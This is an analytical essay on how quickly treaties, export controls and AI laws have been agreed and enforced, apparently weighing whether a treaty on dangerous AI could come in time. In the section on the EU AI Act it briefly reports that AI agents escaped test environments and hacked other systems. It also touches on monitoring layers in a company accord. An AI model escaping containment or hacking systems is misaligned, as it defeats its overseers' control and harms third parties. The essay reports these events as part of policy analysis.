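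Some governments have reached agreements faster by negotiating without reluctant states. In 2007, a group of states frustrated by vetoes in the United Nations talks on conventional weapons began separate negotiations on cluster munitions, which scatter many small bombs over a wide area. They agreed on the goal first, set a two-year deadline and allowed decisions by vote. The resulting convention has 111 signatories, but the United States, Russia and China have not signed. A similar AI treaty could be negotiated quickly and might make dangerous projects less respectable, but it would do almost nothing to stop those projects without the United States and China, the two countries that lead AI development.

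### Guest's estimate for AI

In *Prospects for AI safety agreements between countries* (2023), Oliver Guest, a researcher at Rethink Priorities, uses how long past agreements took to estimate how long it would take to agree on regulating AI training runs, with both the United States and China taking part. He counts from a "risk awareness moment", when policymakers and the public become so worried about extreme risks that drastic measures are possible. His best guess is about four years from then until signature, with a 90 per cent range of two to eight years.

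He reached this figure by averaging five groups of earlier agreements, giving more weight to those he thought more relevant:

| Group of agreements | Weight | Mean duration (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear arms control between Washington and Moscow | 10% | 3.4 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | 20% | 3.9 |
| Nuclear inspection agreements with richer countries under the NPT | 20% | 9.4 |
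| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | 20% | 2.9 |
| Multilateral security agreements proposed by a great power since 1945 | 30% | 3.2 |

The weighted average is 4.5 years. Guest shortened it a little because he expects frightened leaders to hurry, though he notes they might also delay while they learn which safety measures work.

The inspection agreements, which set out how the International Atomic Energy Agency may inspect a country that has joined the NPT, raise the overall average considerably. They took a mean of 9.4 years, while the other four groups average 3.3. Guest measures the time from a country's joining the NPT until its inspection agreement took effect, which has more to do with verification than with negotiation. Still, the delay shows that countries can accept inspections in principle long before they let them begin.

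### What the averages leave out

All these averages cover only negotiations that succeeded. They leave out the Baruch Plan, which was never signed, and the many other agreements that governments discussed and abandoned. According to *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a study by the Washington think tank CNAS, arms control is the exception, and states usually compete in military technology without any limits. Guest searched hard for data on how often proposed agreements succeed and found none. A mean of three or four years therefore doesn't show how likely a negotiation is to succeed.

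The averages also include many negotiations in which nobody was in a hurry. The INF talks stopped for more than a year, and START continued for nine years while both sides kept their weapons. If leaders believed they had two years to prevent human extinction, they would probably not let talks lapse for a year. The historical averages therefore overstate how long alarmed governments would need to reach an agreement. But because the averages leave out failed negotiations, they also make success look more likely than it is.

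Counting only from the moment when leaders became willing, as with the 16 months for INF, might remove the second problem, but that moment is much easier to identify afterwards. The test-ban negotiators also seemed close to success in the spring of 1960, and they would have looked equally willing if no one had shot down a spy plane. Historians remember July 1963 as the moment when leaders became willing partly because a treaty followed.

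The mix of past agreements may also make the averages misleading. CNAS argues that a weapon's military value is the most important influence on whether states will limit it, and that agreements are easier when fewer countries need to take part. Advanced AI could be extremely valuable, which suggests that talks would take longer than the averages imply. But as long as only the United States and China can build the most capable systems, only two governments have to agree, which could shorten the talks. That advantage shrinks as more countries become able to build such systems.

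### Adding up the stages

In its report, the Bristol AI Safety Centre considered whether an agreement would come in time to help, a question Guest had left open. It initially guessed that alarmed governments could reach an agreement in one to two years, especially if they agreed on the principle first and settled the details later. But it used Guest's figure of four years in its forecast because he had studied the question more thoroughly.

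The report also estimates the time needed for verification. Once an agreement is in force, it expects working oversight to take another 6 to 12 months, or perhaps only 1 to 3 with good preparation. Guest thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that states would be following the agreement, formally or informally, within six months of signing it. Suppose that this step takes the full six months unless states apply the agreement from the day they sign it. The totals, counted from the moment of alarm, are then:

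| Assumptions | Alarm to signature | Signature to force | Verification | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guest's estimate, no preparation | 4 years | 6 months | 6–12 months | 5 to 5½ years |
| Guest's estimate, prepared and applied at once | 4 years | none | 1–3 months | just over 4 years |
| Rival guess, no preparation | 1–2 years | 6 months | 6–12 months | 2 to 3½ years |
| Rival guess, prepared and applied at once | 1–2 years | none | 1–3 months | 13 to 27 months |

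If governments become alarmed only when a two-year window opens, only the last set of assumptions leaves any real margin, and even then the agreement could be three months late. If they become alarmed three years earlier, they have five years. On Guest's estimate, an unprepared agreement would then arrive at the deadline or up to six months after it, and a prepared one almost a year early. Preparation and immediate application save about a year, which is less than the difference between Guest's four years and the rival guess, but enough to matter when the timing is close.

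These totals treat Guest's best guess as if it were certain. He pictured the possible durations as a roughly lognormal curve, which has a long tail of slow outcomes. Take four years as its midpoint and two to eight years as its 90 per cent range. The chance of a signature within *t* years of the alarm is then

P(t) = Φ(ln(t/4) / 0.42)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.42 is the spread that fits Guest's range. This gives about 5 per cent within two years, 25 per cent within three and 50 per cent within four.

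Those figures also apply only if serious negotiations take place and would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of serious negotiations at only about 40 per cent, even after both countries had become alarmed and advocates had pushed hard for an agreement. Multiplying the figures by 40 per cent gives a 2 per cent chance of a signed agreement within two years of the alarm, 10 per cent within three and 20 per cent within four. If Guest's numbers are right, work on a treaty that starts only when the window opens is very unlikely to succeed.

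The Bristol report was more optimistic, giving at least a 40 per cent chance that an agreement would come in time. That estimate depended on having many years to reach one. The report cited a review of forecasts whose middle estimate for AI that transforms the world economy was 2045, and said policymakers in the United States and China might already be close to the necessary level of alarm. People who expect dangerous AI within a few years cannot rely on the report's estimate, even if they accept its guesses about how fast governments negotiate.

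## How long export controls have taken and how well they held

A government can impose export controls without the buyer's consent. If other countries make the same goods, it has to persuade them to stop selling them too, but there are usually few such countries and many are allies. Nobody has to ratify a treaty or inspect the buyer's territory, so export controls should work sooner than the treaties with inspections, which took between almost 7 and 17 years from the first talks to the first inspectors.

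### Supplier groups before AI

Exporting countries have formed five important supplier groups since the Second World War.

| Group | What it covers | Trigger | Common rules begin | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom | Western technology for the Soviet bloc | American controls on exports to Europe, March 1948 | January 1950 | 22 months |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | nuclear materials and equipment | India's nuclear test, May 1974 | early 1978 | over 3½ years |
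| Australia Group | ingredients for chemical weapons | UN report on Iraq's use of them, March 1984 | June 1985 | 15 months |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | missiles and their parts | American decision to seek controls, November 1982 | April 1987 | almost 4½ years |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | conventional arms and goods with military uses | end of CoCom, March 1994 | July 1996 | over 2 years |

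Export controls have taken about 2.7 years on average, much less than any treaty with inspectors but not much less than governments have typically taken to negotiate and sign agreements. Only CoCom and the Australia Group would have met a two-year deadline. Most of the time that supplier groups save comes after the negotiations, because members can apply the rules as soon as they agree on them. Members can also apply their own national controls while they negotiate.

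CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, began as an American project. Washington needed most of two years to win over Western European countries, which traded more with the Soviet bloc than the United States did and were reluctant to give up that trade. They agreed informally in November 1949, and the committee started work in Paris two months later. The controls kept the best Western computers out of Soviet hands, and Soviet engineers copied older ones. IBM announced its System/360 computers in 1964, and the Soviet bloc began producing its own versions around 1972, though problems within Soviet industry also contributed to that delay. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway broke the rules by supplying a Leningrad shipyard with machines for making quieter submarine propellers. Western governments found out when someone at a trading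 company involved in the deal reported it.

India made the plutonium for its 1974 nuclear test in a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research. The main nuclear exporters, including the Soviet Union, began meeting in London the following year. Under pressure from Washington, France gave up plans to sell South Korea and Pakistan plants for extracting plutonium. But Pakistan could also make a bomb from enriched uranium. A. Q. Khan, an engineer who had worked for a contractor to a European uranium company, brought designs for enrichment centrifuges to Pakistan, which bought many of the parts from European firms. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. The suppliers did not extend their rules to goods with both civilian and nuclear uses until 1992, after inspectors discovered how many of these goods Iraq had bought.

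The Australia Group formed fastest, partly because several governments had already restricted sales to Iraq and only needed to align their lists. But Iraq kept using chemical weapons until 1988, and Libya built a chemical weapons plant with help from a West German company. The missile regime helped end the Condor II, a missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq, but North Korea did not belong to the regime and sold missiles to Iran, Syria and others.

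The Wassenaar Arrangement is weaker than CoCom because its members cannot veto one another's sales. It is hard to name a major programme that it stopped. In 2002, the US General Accounting Office found that China, which had been seven to ten years behind in chip manufacturing in 1986, was now two years behind or less. The United States was the only member that worried about selling China chipmaking equipment.

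These groups mostly delayed programmes and made them more expensive. Some companies cheated, buyers found goods that were not on the lists, and countries outside the groups sold what members would not. Outside sellers should be less of a problem for AI chips, because so few companies can make the best chips or the machines that produce them. But cheating and purchases of unlisted chips both appeared within months.

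### Issuing a rule

On 7 October 2022, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. The limits on chips took effect two weeks later. Since then the United States has tightened and loosened its controls repeatedly:

| Date | Change | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | licences for the best AI chips and chip-making equipment | tighter |
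| October 2023 | slower chips designed for China also need licences | tighter |
| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule creates worldwide licensing | tighter on paper |
| April 2025 | Nvidia's H20 chip needs a licence | tighter |
| May 2025 | government drops the AI Diffusion Rule | looser |
| July 2025 | government allows H20 sales again | looser |
| November 2025 | government suspends controls on affiliates of listed companies | looser |
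| January 2026 | government will consider sales of the stronger H200 | looser |
| November 2026 | licences for some data centres abroad and for five more countries | tighter |

Nvidia got around the first rule almost at once. The rule covered chips that combined fast arithmetic with fast connections to other chips, so Nvidia slowed the connections and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s before the United States restricted them. The revised rule restricting them took effect on 17 November 2023, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, more than 13 months after the first rule. DeepSeek used about 2,000 H800s to train V3, which MIRI later used as a reference point for its training limit.

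Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15 per cent of the arithmetic power of an H200 but has fast memory, which suits it to running trained models. Chinese customers bought almost 1.5 million of them before the United States restricted sales in April 2025. The United States lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited imports of the chip.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have required licences for advanced chips almost everywhere and, for the first time, for the parameters of some AI models. The Biden administration issued it days before leaving office, and exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of it. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), industry and allied governments protested, and that May the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The Biden administration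 had issued the rule without Congress, so the next administration could abandon it just as easily, although the government formally repealed it only in November 2026.

The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) then ended the presumption against certain chip sales to China and introduced case-by-case review. The change covered the H200, which is about as fast at arithmetic as the H100. Every shipment would have to pass tests by an independent laboratory, and buyers would have to screen remote users. The Council on Foreign Relations estimated that three million H200s in 2026 would give China more computing power than it could produce domestically until at least 2028. ChinaTalk found that orders were still in "regulatory limbo" that spring.

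The rule of November 2026 is the clearest example of how fast a government can act once it has decided. The bureau filed it on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. The government used an "interim final" rule, which let it skip the usual public consultation (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). People can comment for 60 days, but the rule applies in the meantime.

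Its main purpose is to stop Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy. Exporters now need a licence for chips they know will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides significant compute to companies headquartered in China or other countries under American arms embargoes. Data centres that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences for sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees a high risk that buyers will pass chips on, although the bureau exempts American companies that meet reporting requirements.

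"Significant" means more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the government's measure of a chip's speed. An H100 scores a little under 16,000, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. By the formula in MIRI's draft treaty, that many chips could reach the treaty's absolute training limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 15 days. A limit meant to preserve an American lead can be much looser than one meant to prevent anyone from building dangerous AI.

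Although the rule took three days to come into force, the problem it addresses was years old. The Biden administration had proposed in January 2024 that cloud companies identify their customers. That same year, the Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power to Chinese firms and is suspected of diverting chips to China. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that President Trump suggested his commerce secretary might have delayed restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China. Recognising a problem and deciding to act can therefore take much longer than writing the rule, as they can for a treaty.

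### Bringing in allies

The United States needed the Netherlands and Japan to cooperate on export controls because their companies make much of the equipment used in advanced chip factories. Otherwise, Chinese chipmakers could have replaced some American machines with Dutch or Japanese ones.

The three governments reached an understanding in late January 2023, less than four months after the American rule. Japan's controls took effect on 23 July and the Dutch ones on 1 September, between nine and eleven months after the American rule. This was faster than any of the five supplier groups, but it involved only three governments, and the Netherlands, under American pressure, had been refusing to let ASML sell China its most advanced machines since 2019.

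Chinese companies used the delay to stock up. China accounted for 46 per cent of ASML's sales of chip-making machines in the third quarter of 2023, when the Dutch controls were about to begin. These machines last many years, so purchases during a notice period can weaken a control long after it takes effect.

The allies also disagree about how far to go. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, a critical account from 2025, describes the Dutch and Japanese as unwilling participants who still resisted parts of the American approach. In November 2026, more than three years after the Netherlands and Japan introduced their first controls, US senators were still considering a bill to make both countries match American restrictions on sales to Chinese chipmakers. Allies can agree on a first set of controls within a year, but they must keep working to align their rules as the technology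 changes.

### Where China's chips come from

The effect of the controls depends on how many chips China can still use. ChinaTalk estimates its total at 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million:

| Source | H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| rented from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 36% |
| made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 32% |
| bought legally from foreign companies | about 460,000 | 16% |
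| smuggled | 452,000 | 16% |

More than half of this compute reached Chinese users through smuggling or renting. Before November 2026, the renting was mostly legal, so stricter enforcement of the existing rules would not have stopped it. The figure for renting is the least certain, because cloud companies do not disclose how much compute they provide to Chinese customers.

Estimates of chip smuggling have been rising. CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI started with indictments and news investigations, which account for nearly 300,000. It then estimated the amount of undetected smuggling, and made a second estimate from the number of Chinese dealers and the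 size of their sales. The range is wide mainly because authorities might be detecting anything from a tenth to four-fifths of the trade.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that passed servers on to China. Trade records also suggest smuggling on this scale. For 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*.

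Even so, a change in American policy could give China far more chips than smuggling has. Three million H200s would roughly double China's total in a year, while smugglers took about two years to bring in most of their 660,000. Whether export controls lengthen the window therefore depends partly on whether the government keeps them.

Chinese chip production is growing quickly from a small base. Before the controls, Nvidia had about 90 per cent of China's AI chip market. By July 2026, Chinese-made chips had more than half of it, according to *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026). But market share is a poor measure of how much compute China can make, because the controls limited what Nvidia could sell there.

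Epoch AI expects Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, to make 1.5 million chips in 2026, nearly twice as many as in 2025. Their combined computing power would equal that of about 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 per cent of the 23 million H100-equivalents expected from Nvidia. Huawei's newest chip has roughly half the arithmetic performance of the H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022. About a third of Huawei's chips for 2026 also depend on foreign memory from stockpiles or smugglers. If Huawei could use only Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that the best AI chips need, its output could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's until 2028.

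Memory is scarce in China largely because Chinese manufacturers have only recently begun to produce this kind in quantity. Epoch AI expects the weaker performance of Huawei's processors to become the main problem after 2028. Controls on chipmaking equipment prevent Huawei's manufacturer from packing transistors as densely as TSMC can, and China is unlikely to build its own advanced chipmaking machines until after 2030. The equipment controls have probably been more effective than the controls on chips, because chips are much easier to smuggle than a machine that is the size of a bus and needs its manufacturer's engineers to maintain it.

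About 72 per cent of the AI compute produced since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, according to Epoch AI's trade data. The United States would have led without any controls, because its companies design the best chips and spend the most on them, so these figures don't show how much of the gap the controls caused.

### Reaching the rival's models

Export controls take longer to affect a country's AI models than its supply of new chips, because the country keeps the chips it already has. Chinese companies could also buy chips nearly as good as the best American ones until November 2023. DeepSeek trained V3 on chips that Nvidia had sold legally, and released it in December 2024, 26 months after the first American export rule.

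Anthropic's *2028* (2026) estimates that the best American models were at least several months ahead of the best Chinese ones in May 2026. This lead is small compared with the gap in compute. Anthropic attributes the small lead to China's skilled researchers, loopholes in the controls, and distillation, in which developers train a model on the answers of a better one. It thinks closing the loopholes and stopping distillation could produce a lead of 12 to 24 months. It also cites Chinese executives, who name the chip shortage as a main obstacle, as evidence that the controls already matter.

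Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and would benefit from stricter controls. The Chinese executives may want to buy more American chips, but they otherwise have no obvious reason to exaggerate how much they need them. Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, asked the US Senate in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* (2025) where the competition would be without the controls. This is the right comparison, though nobody can observe what would have happened without them.

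A simple calculation suggests how much time a shortage could buy. Call a developer's chips multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms its effective compute. Suppose that a follower's effective compute grows by a factor of *G* each year, and that controls leave it with only 1/*k* of the chips it would otherwise have had. It will then reach any given level later by

ln *k* / ln *G* years

If each year algorithms become three times as efficient, as Scher and colleagues assume, and the follower's stock of chips doubles, *G* is 6. Controls that take away half of the follower's chips then delay it by less than five months, and those that take away nine-tenths delay it by about 15 months. Even if the controls had caused the whole sevenfold gap between the United States and China since 2022, they would have delayed China by only about 13 months.

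The delay could be longer, because a developer with fewer chips can run fewer experiments and so may discover better algorithms more slowly. It could be shorter if the follower copies the leader's discoveries. In either case, even controls that greatly reduce the follower's supply of chips may add only about a year to the window. Extending a two-year window to three years would still be useful, because three years is enough under the more optimistic estimates of how fast alarmed governments could reach a treaty, though not under Guest's estimate of four years.

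### Whether controls help or hinder an agreement

Supporters argue that export controls give governments time and leverage. Anthropic says the prospects for productive safety talks with China are best when the United States has a large lead in AI. With that lead, American companies would feel less pressure to cut corners, and China would have more reason to bargain. The United States can also offer to relax the controls in those talks.

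The United States has already bargained with its export controls, but not for AI safety. In November 2025, as part of a trade truce with China, it suspended for a year a rule that extended the controls to affiliates of listed companies, while China suspended new restrictions on rare-earth minerals. This shows that China will make concessions to get controls relaxed. It also shows that an American government may relax them in exchange for something other than limits on dangerous AI, which would leave it with less to offer later.

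The Cairo Review takes the opposite view, arguing that the controls have blocked progress towards an international safety regime, which cannot work without China, and have encouraged both governments to treat AI as a race that only one can win. If Beijing believed that American companies were close to decisive AI and were using chips made in Taiwan, it might take action against Taiwan that it would not otherwise consider. The article also cites Huawei's efforts to rebuild the whole chip supply chain inside China.

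Export controls have not blocked all cooperation between the United States and China, though the evidence is consistent with controls making a serious agreement harder. In November 2024, two years after the first rule, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Trump left for Asia on the day the November 2026 rule appeared, expecting to meet Xi Jinping for the third time that year. But American officials were preparing for possible Chinese retaliation, according to Hindustan Times' *US tightens AI chip export restrictions ahead of Trump's visit to China* (2026). Neither the meetings nor the nuclear statement would require either country to limit its AI development.

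China was already spending heavily on its own chip industry before 2022, but the export controls gave its AI companies a stronger reason to buy Chinese chips. How much this matters depends on when dangerous AI arrives. If it arrives before 2030, Chinese factories will probably still be far behind, and the push toward self-sufficiency will have done little to offset the delay the controls caused. If it arrives much later, China may have a chip supply that no foreign government can cut off, and the United States would have lost a source of leverage.

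Smuggling also complicates a later treaty, because smuggled chips are among the hardest for inspectors to trace. An amnesty for owners who declared them could help, but the United States would have to offer it to the companies its export controls were meant to keep from getting the chips.

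## How fast governments have acted on AI

American officials put their latest chip rule into force in three days. Rules for AI itself have taken from four months to more than five years, and most of what governments have produced quickly is not binding.

Government measures on AI fall into four kinds. A declaration sets out aims or promises that nobody can enforce. A channel lets governments talk to or warn each other. A law binds companies or states. A verified limit caps what developers may build and lets outsiders check that they comply. Supporters of a treaty need a verified limit, and by December 2026 no government had agreed to one.

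| Measure | Proposed or announced | Takes effect | Time taken | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, powers over general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2026 | 5 years 3 months | law |
| EU AI Act, duties for high-risk uses | April 2021 | December 2027 and August 2028 | 6 years 7 months to 7 years 3 months | law |
| China's rules for generative AI | April 2023 | August 2023 | 4 months | law |
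| California's frontier AI law | January 2025 | January 2026 | 1 year | law |
| Council of Europe convention | April 2022 (talks begin) | after five ratifications | 2 years 5 months to signature | law, once in force |
| Bletchley Declaration | June 2023 | November 2023 | 5 months | declaration |
| UN scientific panel and dialogue | September 2024 | August 2025 | 11 months | channel |
| US-China AI dialogue | May 2026 | September 2026 | 4 months | channel |
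| US-China incident channel | September 2026 | no date announced | unknown | channel |
| White House Accord | September 2026 | September 2026 | under a month | declaration |
| Paris Call | November 2026 | November 2026 | under a month | declaration |
| Shenzhen understanding on military AI | November 2026 | November 2026 | under a month | declaration |
| UN framework for AI risks | November 2026 | November 2027, if governments agree | a year, if on time | declaration so far |
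| Manchester Compact | November 2026 | 2027 at the earliest | unknown | declaration so far |

### Europe's law

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal banned a few uses of AI and put strict duties on "high-risk" ones, such as choosing whom to hire. It barely covered general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks and which worry people in this dispute. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament added duties for the makers of such models in June 2023. Negotiators settled the main points in December 2023, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

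Lawmakers had built in time to prepare. The duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now evaluate the models, restrict their sale and fine their makers up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). Of the 63 months between proposal and enforcement, making the law took 39 and the wait to enforce it took 24. Counting from June 2023, when Parliament added the duties, the EU took a little over three years. That is a fairer measure of how fast it responds to a new kind of AI, but it is still too slow for a two-year window.

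The high-risk duties were also due to begin in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed for compliance were not ready. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), the amendment took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the original deadline. The duties now begin in December 2027, or in August 2028 for AI inside products that EU safety law already covers.

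So the EU can change its law in eight months when a deadline forces it to, although in this case it did so to postpone rules. The same amendment banned "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs into fake nudes. That ban applied from 2 December 2026, little more than a year after the Commission proposed the amendment. But few people defend such apps, while a limit on frontier AI would face opposition from some of the world's richest companies.

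Under the AI Act, a model is presumed to pose a "systemic risk" if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The developer must then test the model, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The Act does not cap how capable a model may be, so the developer may go on building larger models. MIRI's draft treaty would forbid training runs that use even a tenth of the Act's threshold.

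The first serious test of the Commission's powers may come soon. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, possibly that month, after both disclosed that their AI agents had escaped test environments and hacked other systems. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). If they are right, the law does little about a system that becomes dangerous before its release, which is when Yudkowsky expects the catastrophe. The Act also excludes military and national security uses.

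China and California moved faster than the European Union, where 27 governments had to negotiate. Chinese regulators published draft rules for generative AI in April 2023 and put a softer version into force that August. California's law took about a year, though the governor had vetoed a stronger bill in 2024. It requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, while the Chinese rules mostly concern what public chatbots may produce. These laws are evidence that one government can act within two years, but they are little evidence of how fast it could impose a halt, which would cost its companies far more.

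### Conventions, summits and the United Nations

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, produced the first binding treaty on AI. Its members and several other countries, including the United States, began negotiating in April 2022 and opened the treaty for signature in September 2024. That is faster than Guest's estimate of four years for a US-China agreement. But the treaty is about human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It exempts national defence, lets states leave out activities that protect national security, and has no inspectors. It needs five ratifications to enter into force and did not get them in its first year, which fits the wider pattern of states signing agreements without ratifying them.

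The first AI summit was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, five months after the British government announced it. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The summit also commissioned the first *International AI Safety Report*.

At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised to define levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep it below those levels. This is the closest the summits have come to a limit, but each company sets its own levels and judges whether its models have reached them. In Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain refused to sign the final declaration. Governments held a fourth summit in New Delhi a year later, and still had no binding commitment after more than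 two years of meetings.

The United Nations has been slower and has so far created only advisory bodies. In September 2024 its members agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. The General Assembly took 11 months to establish them and another six to appoint the panel's 40 members, over American objections. The panel can summarise evidence but cannot prescribe policy or deal with military AI.

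On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026). To meet that deadline, UN members would have to move faster than they did when they set up and staffed an advisory panel. Guterres's term ends on 31 December, so someone else will have to hold them to the deadline.

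### Washington and Beijing

A treaty to halt dangerous AI would need the United States and China above all. Their previous official talks on AI, which Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to in November 2023, ended after one meeting, in Geneva in May 2024.

Trump and Xi tried again in Beijing in May 2026, when they agreed to launch an AI dialogue between their governments, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* China's commerce ministry announced that officials held the first session in September, during a round of trade talks (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Xi then paid a state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) includes among the results the AI dialogue, with another session due in November, and a channel for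 communicating about AI incidents.

*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese text beside the White House's version, which has nearly the same wording but calls the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue". Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has ordered federal agencies to replace it. The dialogue is therefore about AI in general, not specifically about systems far more capable than people.

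The US and China agreed on the AI incident channel within about four months of deciding to talk, much faster than the 14 months it took to agree on the US-Soviet hotline of 1963. But the hotline agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. Almost eight weeks after the Washington summit, nobody had said publicly who would staff the AI channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). These details matter because a warning is useful only if someone on the other side is ready to receive it and knows what to do.

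US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent gave the fullest description of the dialogue in a speech on 10 November. *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing models before release and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command". Shared testing methods could later help negotiators decide what to verify. But neither government has committed to slowing AI down, according to *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), and *Trump hails 'very productive' talks with China's Xi* (2026) reports that both presidents had rejected calls from the American technology industry to do so.

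Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. The earlier agreement between Biden and Xi had covered only nuclear weapons. But according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent first applied the new agreement to "any military decisions", then said that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The second version would allow armies to use autonomous AI in smaller operations. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how the understanding would work.

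The Chinese account is vaguer still. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but it does not mention a military agreement. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the two leaders also agreed to set minimum guardrails for AI safety. Xinhua did not report that agreement, so the BigGo article is weak evidence of a commitment.

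Neither summit produced any rule on how large a training run may be, what research a company may do or who may inspect a data centre. The military understanding concerns AI that an army chooses to use, so it would not help with a misaligned system that escaped from a company's laboratory. The incident channel could carry a warning about such a system, but only after something had gone wrong.

The dialogue also depends on wider relations between the United States and China. It began as part of their trade talks, and the two governments have left the future of their tariff truce to a meeting in Miami in mid-December. China has broken off security talks over unrelated disputes before. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan.

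### Promises from companies and smaller groups

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers:

1. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, and makes sure they do not hack other systems.
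2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. A committee of independent board members oversees the whole arrangement.

The third layer resembles the embedded evaluators that Amodei had proposed earlier that month, but the auditor would judge whether a company's controls work, not whether its next model is too dangerous to build. A company that ignored the findings would break no law. Trump called the accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* (Open Magazine, 2026) reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal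 force. That would make the quickest of the American measures much more useful. Trump made it look less likely in Shenzhen, where he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*, 2026).

Some governments have acted without the two leading powers, the United States and China. On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the text has no deadlines or common risk limits, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. The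 absence of the most important states weakens the call, as it does the convention on cluster munitions, which moved quickly because those states stayed out.

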